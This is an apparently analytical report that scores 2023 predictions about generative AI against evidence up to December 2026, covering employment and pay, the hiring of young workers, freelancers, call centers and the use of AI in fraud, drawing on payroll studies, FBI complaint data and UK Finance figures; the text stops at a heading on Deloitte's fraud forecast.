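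In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), the outplacement firm Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast recommend checking whether the employer can name the work that AI will change, which is a useful test. Procter & Gamble's plan at least names a part of the business and a date. In November, consumer goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI, and Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said the companies were tying AI to long-term plans for how to do the work. Such cuts are harder to dismiss as a correction of pandemic hiring in the technology industry.

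The count could also be too low. Employers who cut jobs because of AI don't have to say so, and the count leaves out jobs that companies never fill. IBM's 2023 plan mostly involved unfilled jobs, since Krishna was talking about not replacing people who left. The layoff figures are therefore a reasonable measure of how often companies cite AI, but not of how many jobs it has eliminated.

### Wrong, or just early?

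Estimates of exposure to AI were high in 2023, but job losses afterward were small. People who expected large losses may have misunderstood how AI affects work. Or the losses may be delayed, since the estimates included no timeline and companies adopt new technology slowly. Goldman's economists had already noted evidence for the second explanation: productivity took about 20 years to surge after the invention of the electric motor and the personal computer.

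Use at work has grown quickly but is far from universal. In Canada, 17% of workers used generative AI on the job in September 2024 and 30% did ten months later, according to the Business Council of Alberta's *Canadians are increasingly using AI on the job* (2026). In an American survey cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), 46% of adults were using LLMs at work by mid-2025. These figures count people who use AI at work, not businesses that have reorganized around it, so they do not show when Goldman's ten years began. Even if half of businesses had adopted AI by the end of 2025, the period would run until the end of 2035.

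Exposure scores were good predictors of who would use AI. Wilson (2026), in *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*, reports that 53.8% of workers in highly exposed jobs where AI is likely to complement people used it, compared with 14.2% in jobs with low exposure. The scores have been much less useful for predicting which occupations would shrink. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) tries to improve on them with "observed exposure", which gives more weight to tasks that people already use AI for at work, especially when they hand over the whole task. The difference between the two measures is a rough guide to how much adoption is still to come.

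Early adopters mostly aren't cutting jobs, which suggests that slow adoption isn't the whole explanation. Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned as much and worked as many hours as other workers. In France, employment at firms that used AI heavily stayed about the same relative to other firms, and most Canadian adopters reported no change in employment. This is evidence against the idea that adoption by itself quickly destroys jobs.

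The evidence so far does not rule out larger losses from deeper adoption. An employer has little reason to dismiss anyone because a tool saves 3% of a worker's time, but might do so if a system can do most of the job. AI improved a great deal in 2025 and 2026, and the surge in cuts blamed on AI came after most of these studies' data ended. The forecast of rapid mass job loss was wrong, but this evidence is a much weaker guide to how AI will affect employment by 2030.

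### Verdicts on jobs and pay

| Claim | Measure and threshold | Verdict, end of 2025 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass displacement: generative AI sharply reduces employment by the end of 2025 | A loss of 1% of American jobs | Overstated | Overstated |
| Goldman's illustration: AI replaces some jobs within ten years of wide adoption | 7% of American jobs | Not yet due | Not yet due |
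| IBM: AI and automation replace back-office roles by 2028 | 30% of those roles | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| World Economic Forum: more jobs disappear than appear by 2027 | A net loss of 2% | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Pay: generative AI lowers average pay in exposed jobs by the end of 2025 | A fall of 2% | Overstated | Overstated |
| Bargaining power: AI shifts power from workers to companies by the end of 2025 | No agreed measure | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
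| Little effect: total employment barely changes because of AI by the end of 2025 | A change of less than 1% | Borne out | Borne out |

A loss of 1% of American jobs would be about 1.6 million jobs. If all the losses had come from the 19% of workers with the highest exposure, employment in their occupations would have fallen by about 5% relative to other occupations, and the Yale researchers would probably have noticed. Employers had blamed AI for only about 72,000 announced cuts by the end of 2025. A threshold of 0.1% would have made the claim impossible to score, because ordinary changes in the economy would hide a loss that small. The verdict does not apply to Marcus, who told the Senate that the break with the past might take ten years or a hundred.

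Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about bargaining power is harder to judge. The conclusion about pay relies on the Danish study and on American payroll data, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies mainly adjusted employment rather than pay, with the job losses among young workers. But workers can lose power without losing pay, for example if they accept heavier workloads because they fear being replaced. Humlum and Vestergaard found that little of the time workers saved turned into higher wages. This is consistent with employers keeping the gains, though time savings of 3% left little to share. Denmark also has strong unions, so its results may be a poor guide to countries where workers have less protection.

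Altman came closest to predicting little overall effect when he told senators that GPT-4 would automate some jobs away and that better ones would appear. So far, total employment has fit the first half of that prediction better than the second, since the Danish records show only a few workers moving into better-paid jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor were also right to doubt that a model's exam scores showed how much work it could take over. By 2025 millions of people were using AI to do their jobs, so a forecast that it would barely change work itself would have understated its effect.

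## Were young workers and freelancers hit first?

Total employment can grow while one group loses a lot of work. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, and 50 of them are in their early twenties and have jobs that are highly exposed to AI. If employment in that group falls by a fifth, the town loses 10 jobs, or 1% of the total. If employment among the other 950 grows by 2%, the town gains 19 jobs, so the official count rises by 9 and doesn't show the loss.

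### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence of a hidden loss comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure score and compared employment in each group by age.

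Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Almost none of this is visible in the totals. Since 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 held exposed jobs, the decline in those jobs would have cut the age group's employment by about 6% on its own, but growth in other jobs offset most of that, and the group's employment fell only 1.9%. Workers of that age make up less than a tenth of the sample, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%.

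The study's headline figure has grown with each version, partly because the measure changed. The first version, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised to 16% in November. Both figures came from comparisons within firms, which remove the effect of any trouble that affects a firm's exposed and unexposed jobs equally. The 19% figure comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the gap on this simpler measure was already 15% in July 2025. It therefore widened by four points in about a year, rather than the six points implied by comparing 19% with the first version's 13%.

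The evidence from within firms has weakened. For the 2026 version, the researchers improved how they matched job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing titles. When they applied their original sample rules to the new data, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of jobs shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In the next most exposed fifth, the estimated decline was still about 12%.

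The decline came from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not from young people leaving those jobs at a higher rate, so it does not show up in counts of announced layoffs. Base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed jobs. The losses were largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rather than use it as a helper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is better at replacing knowledge learned from textbooks than knowledge gained through years of practice.

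### Interest rates and the technology boom

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet blamed interest rates instead. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. About 38% of workers in those occupations were in information, finance or professional services, compared with fewer than 2% in the least exposed fifth. The economists consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

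They also explained why any hiring freeze would affect young workers most. In an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or firing would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by 25%, because its oldest members would move up to the next group and nobody would replace them. Older groups would also lose members as they aged, but would gain others from the group below.

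A fall in young workers' employment therefore doesn't prove that employers prefer AI to juniors. But this doesn't explain why the freeze was deeper in jobs exposed to AI, and interest rates seem to account for only part of that difference. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. In the 2026 version of the Stanford economists' study, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for rate sensitivity left that number almost unchanged. The adjustment is imperfect because it uses estimates from before 2020 that mostly capture effects on goods industries. But the gap also kept widening after rates peaked and started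 to fall.

An independent estimate falls between the two positions. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gave interest rates a much larger role. The researchers used unemployment insurance claims to estimate each occupation's unemployment risk. The risk in exposed jobs rose with the Federal Reserve's rate, and once they accounted for this, the period after ChatGPT's release added almost nothing. However, new graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so these records will miss most of the damage if it comes from jobs that firms never fill.

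The end of the hiring boom in technology is a less convincing explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms or computer occupations, their results were similar. This also makes it unlikely that the main cause was a 2022 tax change that raised the cost of employing software developers. Young people in exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic, so some decline afterward was to be expected. Their relative position rose about 13 points above its level in 2018 and 2019, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, which were over by November 2022, only reversed the boom, so the end of the boom doesn't explain the other 17.

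### A decline that began too early

The timing of the decline is a harder problem for the Stanford study. Iscenko and Curto Millet pointed out that almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Large employers rarely reorganize within a few months, and OpenAI had let companies build ChatGPT's technology into their own software only since March. It did not launch a corporate version until August.

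Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in jobs exposed to AI began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI was the cause, the risk should have risen faster after the release. They also found, using the LinkedIn profiles of more than ten million people, that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were getting fewer highly exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and that this began months before the release. These graduates were getting fewer well-paid jobs too, which suggests that the market for graduates was weak in general.

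Job postings show a similar pattern. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) reports that postings for exposed occupations began falling behind before 2022, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within those occupations, openings for junior and senior staff fell at about the same rate, as one would expect from the hiring-freeze example.

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted much of the criticism about timing. When they adjusted for changes at each firm, the decline in exposed jobs became clear only in 2024, and they wrote that other causes probably explained at least part of the earlier declines. AI is a much more plausible cause of a decline that started in 2024, because by then models had improved and companies had had time to adopt them.

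Another possibility is that employers acted early because they expected AI to take over junior work. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) suggests this and notes that some prominent companies changed their hiring in early 2023 and cited AI as the reason. But in an experiment cited by Frank and colleagues, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

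### Remote work, education and exposure scores

The Stanford result holds across different exposure scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five others, and employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 10% to 13% with each. The New York Fed's score draws on people's actual use of Claude, but the Stanford economists also found their usual pattern with data on Claude use. The two studies probably disagree because the New York Fed counts job postings and the Stanford study counts employees.

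A more serious difficulty is that many exposed jobs can also be done from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work is the more likely cause of the fall in junior hiring. Beginners are harder to supervise and train remotely, so a firm whose staff work from home has more reason to hire experienced people. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The junior share of new hires was 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries, according to Fortune (2026).

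Lambert and Schindler compared occupations one standard deviation above and below the average in exposure to AI and in suitability for remote work. Considered separately, each measure predicted a fall of about five points in the junior share by 2025. But the two measures are strongly correlated (0.77). When the researchers included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to nothing.

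Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran the same test on their payroll data and got the opposite result, with the effect of AI growing and that of remote work shrinking. The two teams used almost the same method, so the difference must come mainly from the data. Lambert and Schindler used résumés and identified junior hires by position and work history, while Brynjolfsson's team used payroll records and identified junior workers by age. Neither source is clearly better for this question. Remote work and AI may also have acted together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which AI could then take over.

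The Stanford estimate changes most when adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, which cuts the 18-point decline to 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates for young adults have lagged at every level of education, so at least some of the lag has little to do with graduate jobs.

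The loss is best established for office jobs in business, so the 19% figure should not be applied to all young Americans either. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs grew by only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial firms, where both showed a gap of more than 20 points. They differed most on education, health care and public administration.

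### Junior hiring in other data

Tucker's results come from government records on employers and their workers, so they do not depend on which firms are ADP clients. In the most exposed industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it was stable in less exposed ones. Hiring dropped almost immediately. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms were replacing people in a smaller workforce.

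Hosseini and Lichtinger asked whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that stopped hiring juniors. They searched almost 200 million job postings for roles dedicated to building generative AI into a company's work, and found 10,433 firms that had advertised one by March 2025. These were 3.7% of the firms in their data but employed about 16% of the workers. After six quarters, junior employment at these firms had fallen about 9% relative to other firms, mostly because of slower hiring, while senior employment kept growing.

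This is better evidence about AI than a comparison of occupations, because it separates firms that use AI from firms that don't. But firms that invest in AI differ from others in many ways, and Frank and colleagues note that junior employment in the same data had already flattened by mid-2022. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline among early-career workers, but it was no worse at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot may be much less drastic than hiring a specialist to automate their work.

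The Banque de France found that fewer young people were getting permanent contracts in exposed occupations, which is closer to the American pattern. Lambert and Schindler describe British research in which highly exposed firms cut jobs, mainly junior ones.

Economists disagree about how much of this to attribute to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (June 2026) blames a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, which is always hard on people looking for a first job. Yet the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in youth unemployment in the bank's region to changes in labor demand linked to AI.

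### Freelancers, translators and illustrators

Freelancers lost work quickly. A client can stop using a freelancer without laying anyone off, redesigning the business or signing a corporate software contract, so the objection that companies could not have reorganized by mid-2023 is much weaker for them.

*Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, examined job posts on a large online freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that is harder to automate. Image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17%. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork and found smaller losses. After ChatGPT's release, those in writing-related fields got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. The two sets of figures can't be compared directly, because the first covers jobs that clients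 advertised and the second covers the work and earnings of people already on a platform.

Experience seemed to protect employees, but it did not protect freelancers. Hui and his colleagues found that freelancers with the best records suffered at least as much as others, and possibly more. A senior employee has responsibilities and knowledge of the firm that AI can't easily replace. A highly rated freelance copywriter sells much the same product as a beginner, only better, and some clients may have decided that ChatGPT's version was good enough.

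In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. Translators might also have lost some of this work anyway, because tools such as Google Translate had been reducing demand for years. Illustrators faced no comparable technology before 2022, so their losses are easier to attribute to generative AI.

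### Call centers

Companies began using chatbots early on for customer service, one of the occupations in which the Stanford economists found a steep decline in employment among young workers. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call center employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries.

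In the Philippines, a center of the industry, call center employment has by contrast nearly doubled, reaching 2 million between 2016 and 2025, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. One explanation is that AI makes it easier to serve foreign customers. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier. Others the magazine interviewed thought AI was not yet good enough to replace the workers.

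Jobs can grow in one country while falling overall, since companies can move work to cheaper places while they automate some of it. The near doubling over nine years also includes many years before ChatGPT, and growth may have slowed. The average was almost 8% a year, but the Philippine industry association reported about 60,000 new jobs in 2025, which would be roughly 3% growth. The Philippine figures show that chatbots have not wiped out offshore call centers, but they are weak evidence that AI is helping them grow.

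### Who foresaw this in 2023?

The best-known estimates of 2023 ranked occupations, not age groups. Goldman's economists and *GPTs are GPTs* correctly pointed to office work, and *GPTs are GPTs* also found that better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. Neither predicted that a 23-year-old and a 45-year-old in the same occupation would fare so differently. Anthropic's Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, but only in May 2025, when the gap between younger and older workers was already close to 15%.

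If anything, research in 2023 suggested that AI would benefit beginners. Experiments in writing and customer support found that it helped inexperienced workers most, and Brynjolfsson co-wrote one of the main studies. That November, Fudzilla's *AI is creating, not destroying jobs* (2023) reported research published by the European Central Bank in which AI had created jobs "especially for the young and highly skilled". That research covered the years before generative AI, so it was a poor guide to ChatGPT's effects.

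Hosseini and Lichtinger explain how the experiments could be right even if the conclusion was wrong. If AI makes each junior faster and takes over some junior tasks, a firm needs fewer juniors for the same work. Juniors gain only if they can move up into work that seniors used to do, and the researchers found little sign of this in job postings. The experiments measured how well people did a task once they had the job, so they are weak evidence of how many people employers will hire.

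IBM's Krishna probably came closest to describing how the losses would happen, with his plan to shrink the back office by not replacing people who left. His plan covered one company and did not mention age, but young people lost out mainly because hiring slowed.

Critics of the extinction debate were more accurate about freelancers. Narayanan and Kapoor had named artists among the people AI was already harming. Bender and Hanna had warned that employers would bring people back at lower pay to correct AI output, which resembles what has happened to translators. In the Society of Authors survey, 43% of translators said generative AI had reduced the value of their income.

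### Verdicts on young workers and freelancers

| Claim, due by the end of 2025 | Measure and threshold | Verdict, end of 2025 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs fall behind their peers | A gap of 10% in American payroll data | Borne out | Borne out |
| AI causes most of that gap | More than half of it | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| AI creates jobs especially for the young | Faster growth for young workers in exposed jobs than in others | Overstated | Overstated |
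| Freelance writers and illustrators lose work to AI | 10% fewer job posts on a large platform | Borne out | Borne out |
| Call centers shrink worldwide | Employment 5% below its peak | Overstated | Borne out late |

The verdict on call centers assumes that employment declined steadily, which would have put it about 4% below its peak at the end of 2025. If the threshold had been 3%, the claim would have come true on time. The verdict covers only the number of jobs, not why it fell, because Revelio's total does not separate the effect of chatbots from that of weak demand or other software.

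Good studies conflict on the second row, which matters most for judging the 2023 warnings. By Tucker's estimate, interest rates account for at most a quarter of the decline, but remote work and education could account for much of the remainder. In Lambert and Schindler's data, AI's share of the decline is close to zero. Payroll records that show which firms use AI, and for what, could narrow that range, but ADP gave the Stanford economists its data without the firms' names.

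## How much of the growth in fraud is due to AI?

Fraud was one of the few harms that both sides of the 2023 debate expected to grow. The warnings were mainly about cloned voices of relatives, flawless phishing (messages that pose as a trusted sender to get passwords or money), and criminals who could target thousands of people at once.

In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, warned that a scammer could clone a relative's voice from a short clip posted online and phone the family with a fake emergency. In a report on ChatGPT the same month, Europol, the European Union's police agency, noted that bad grammar had often helped people recognize phishing, and that criminals with little English could now write convincing messages quickly and in large numbers. Neither agency forecast how much money people would lose.

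Survey figures were not very reliable. In spring 2023, the security software company McAfee polled about 7,000 adults in seven countries, and one in ten said an AI voice scam had targeted them personally. A tenth of American adults would be about 26 million people. By comparison, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 17,823 for 2023 in the category that covers both romance scams and fake family emergencies. Most victims never file a complaint, but the size of the gap suggests that many respondents were describing ordinary scam calls. They had no reliable way to tell a cloned voice from a human impostor on a bad line.

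Alexander made the most specific guess about what kind of scam would dominate. He predicted in Astral Codex Ten that deceptive chatbots would mostly promote cryptocurrency, because people rarely change their minds about big political questions and anyone who owned a persuasive bot would do better to sell a Ponzi scheme. He gave no probability or date.

### AI-written phishing in experiments

In the first experiments, people wrote the most effective phishing emails. In 2023, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 112 volunteers. Between 30% and 44% clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19% to 28% for generic phishing and 69% to 79% for emails people wrote using a set of psychological rules. IBM's security researchers ran a similar test on employees of a healthcare company that year, and 11% clicked on the AI's email while 14% clicked on the human team's. The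 AI's email took about five minutes to produce, compared with about 16 hours for the human team's.

By 2024, AI phishing emails had become as effective as those written by human experts. Heiding and colleagues tested newer models on 101 people that year, using software that also researched each target automatically. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails checked by a person.

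Only about 25 people received each kind of email, so the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point difference between the AI and the experts. It also did not test whether anyone would go on to hand over money. The result still fits Europol's warning fairly well. AI's phishing emails were no better than an expert's, but AI made that quality cheap to produce, which matters most for ordinary criminals who used to send generic emails.

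### The Arup case

In the best-known AI fraud of the period, an employee in Hong Kong sent $25 million to criminals in January 2024. The chief financial officer who told her to send the money on a video call was a deepfake, as were all the other colleagues on the call, according to Deloitte, a consultancy that advises banks on fraud. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that the victim was the British engineering firm Arup.

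Criminals were impersonating executives by email long before they had deepfakes. The FBI counted 21,832 cases of business email fraud in 2022, with losses of about $2.7 billion. But in the Hong Kong case, the fraud would probably have failed without AI. Police said the employee had suspected that the first message was phishing, and that the deepfake video call overcame her doubts.

A single theft of this size can distort the statistics. In 2025, American businesses filed 135 complaints about email and executive impersonation scams involving AI, with reported losses of $30 million. Another theft as large as Arup's would nearly have doubled those losses. In Britain, all scams in which someone posed as a chief executive or other senior manager, with or without AI, cost £5.6 million in 2025, little more than a quarter of what Arup lost. If video calls like the one used against Arup had become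 common, these totals would probably be much higher.

### The FBI's count of AI complaints

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It labeled 22,364 of them (2.2%) "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

The average loss was about $39,900 in an AI-related complaint and $20,700 across all complaints. Most of this gap arises because investment scams, the costliest common type, made up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of all complaints. If AI-related investment scams had cost the average for all investment scams, and other AI-related complaints the average for all other complaints, the AI-related average would still have been about $33,600. The mix of scams therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, so the gap doesn't show that AI makes scams twice as lucrative.

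| Type of scam, 2025 | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share of losses | AI share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tech or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Romance and family emergency | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | 2.7% |
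| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Phishing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | 2.2% |

Scams using cloned voices of relatives, a vivid fear in 2023, make up very little of the losses in these figures. The FBI put losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a loved one in trouble, at just over $5 million. Even if every one of those calls used a cloned voice, they would account for about 0.6% of AI-related losses and 0.02% of all losses. The total may be low partly because these scams are limited to what a family can send in an afternoon, while an investment scam can drain a retirement account over several months.

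### What the AI label misses and what it lets in

The count is most likely to miss AI in written messages, because readers can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a well-written email. AI's 0.4% share of phishing complaints is therefore very weak evidence that criminals rarely use it for phishing. Voice and video fakes should be easier to notice, at least afterward, when the real relative or manager denies calling.

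The FBI argues that many victims of investment fraud don't realize AI was involved, citing the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the figures would look the same if most investment scammers weren't using AI.

Many victims also never report the fraud. The FTC's 2026 testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy*, cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimated that fraud could have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Underreporting makes the reported losses from AI fraud too low, but it changes AI's share only if victims of AI scams are more or less likely to report than other victims.

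Other errors make the count too high. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that contains a reference to AI, so a victim's guess that AI was involved is enough. A complaint about a scammer who promised profits from an AI trading program would also qualify, even if a person wrote the whole pitch. Such promises are common enough that the FTC has taken several companies to court for exaggerating what their AI could do or earn. Complaints with references to AI account for 38% of losses in the copyright and counterfeiting category, but some of them may be about AI products rather than criminals who used AI.

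Even when a scam is correctly labeled as using AI, AI may not have caused the loss, since a human scammer with a script might have taken the same money. As a rough illustration, suppose half of the $893 million was lost in scams that actually used AI, and victims recognized AI in only a fifth of such scams. Losses in scams that used AI would then be about $2.2 billion, or 11% of the total. If a quarter of that money would not have been lost without AI, the losses due to AI would be about $560 million, or 2.7% of the total. All three assumptions are guesses. The $893 million probably understates losses in scams that used AI, since missed cases are likely to outweigh false mentions, but it could be higher or lower than the losses AI caused.

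### Fraud was growing before ChatGPT

This was the first year the FBI separated out AI, as the trade site PPC Land pointed out, so there is no earlier count to compare it with. The totals for all fraud go back much further. In the table below, the first column is the FBI's total for internet crime and the second is the FTC's for consumer fraud. The third comes from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the British banking trade association, and covers authorized payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks people into sending the money themselves.

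| Year | US internet crime | US consumer fraud | UK authorized payment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | About $3 billion | £421 million |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | Over $6 billion | £583 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | Nearly $9 billion | £485 million |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | Over $10 billion | £460 million |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | Over $12 billion | £484 million |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $15.9 billion | £576 million |

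ChatGPT came out too late in 2022 to affect that year's losses. The FBI's annual total had already more than doubled in the two years to 2022, and it took another three years to double again.

How much of the growth in fraud AI explains depends on how much fraud would have grown without it. A straight line through the FBI's loss totals for 2020 and 2022 reaches about $19.5 billion in 2025, $1.4 billion below the real figure. If losses had instead kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would have reached almost $40 billion, so by that measure growth slowed. For the FTC's figures, even the straight line ends above the real total. Neither projection reliably shows what would have happened without AI, because the pandemic moved so much of life online in 2020 and 2021 that growth might have slowed afterward. But both show that the increase after 2022 is not, by itself, evidence of AI's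 effect. The FTC's database also includes complaints from the FBI, so the agreement between the two American series is weaker evidence than it seems.

The FBI's AI label gives a second way to estimate AI's contribution. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about $10.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. If AI caused all $893 million of the losses that the FBI labeled as AI-related, and there were no such losses in 2022, AI would account for about 8% of the rise. To account for half of the rise, AI would have to have caused about six times that amount.

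British losses have not risen steadily. Authorized fraud grew 19% in 2025 but was still slightly below its 2021 peak, even before adjusting for inflation. Total payment fraud, including stolen cards and hacked accounts, was £1.28 billion in 2025 and £1.31 billion in 2021. The London newspaper City AM reported the 2025 figures under the headline *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, but UK Finance has no count of AI cases. Its report does include a foreword in which BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, describe criminals using AI to personalize and automate their attacks.

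### Which scams grew, and why

Losses to impersonation scams fell in Britain between 2022 and 2025, although these scams should have grown fastest if cloned voices and faces were driving fraud. According to UK Finance, losses to people posing as the police or a bank fell from £110 million to £56 million, and losses to people posing as other organizations fell from £68 million to £37 million. Fraud through telephone banking, where criminals might use a cloned voice to get past a bank's voice recognition, fell to its lowest level on record. UK Finance attributes that drop partly to the recognition software and partly to the declining use of telephone banking.

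The share of authorized fraud losses that began with a phone call or text message also fell, from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025. This is some evidence against voice cloning as a major cause, but the share of losses with no known starting point rose from 4% to 24% over the same period, and some of those may have begun with a call or text.

Better defenses could also have hidden an effect of AI. British banks now check whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay, and warn customers during the payment. Both measures work well against someone who diverts a payment meant for a bank or a solicitor, but they do much less when the victim intends to pay the scammer, as in a fake investment or romance. The scams that grew were of this second kind, and British investment fraud almost doubled from £114 million in 2022 to £221 million in 2025. UK Finance warns that many of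 these scams began well before 2025, because victims can take years to realize they were defrauded.

In the United States, losses to people posing as government officials nearly doubled, from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025. Only $7 million of these losses was reported as AI-related, so AI could explain much of the increase only if victims almost never noticed it. Losses to business email compromise, which includes fake instructions from executives, rose from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $3.05 billion in 2025, an increase that inflation alone would account for.

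Investment fraud accounted for almost half of the growth in American losses after 2023. The number of complaints rose 84% in two years while the average loss barely changed, so these scammers were reaching more victims rather than taking more from each one. This is probably the best sign of AI's influence in the data set, because we would expect the same pattern if AI let scammers run more conversations at once, and the FBI reports that they do use it this way.

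But the same pattern would appear if the criminals had just hired, or enslaved, more people. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organized crime groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run them. These groups had very cheap labor for long, friendly conversations before LLMs could hold them. An LLM might make the scams more profitable, by letting each worker handle more targets or write to them in better English, without being the reason the scams exist.

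Cryptocurrency is another cause. It gives criminals a fast way to move large sums abroad, and complaints that mention it accounted for $11.4 billion of the FBI's total, or 54%. Criminals then target the victims again. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that people posing as law firms or officials and offering to recover lost cryptocurrency caused an estimated $1.4 billion in losses in 2025. That is more than all the losses in AI-related complaints, and this kind of scam requires little more than a list of past victims.

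Social media companies also help scammers reach people. The FTC reports that Americans lost over $2 billion in fiscal year 2025 to scams that began on social media, more than through any other means of contact. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta let suspicious advertisers collect up to 32 automated strikes for financial fraud before banning them. AI and advertising can reinforce each other, since many of these ads use deepfakes of celebrities, but scammers, like political propagandists, still have to pay for an audience.

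Alexander's guess has held up well when measured by money lost. Complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency accounted for $659 million in 2025, or 74% of AI-related losses. These complaints made up only 34% of AI-related complaints, because people also reported extortion, harassment and stolen data. The figures cover deepfakes and AI sales pitches as well as chatbots, so they don't test his exact claim. But cryptocurrency plays a much larger part in AI-related fraud than in fraud overall.

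### Is Deloitte's $40 billion forecast on course?

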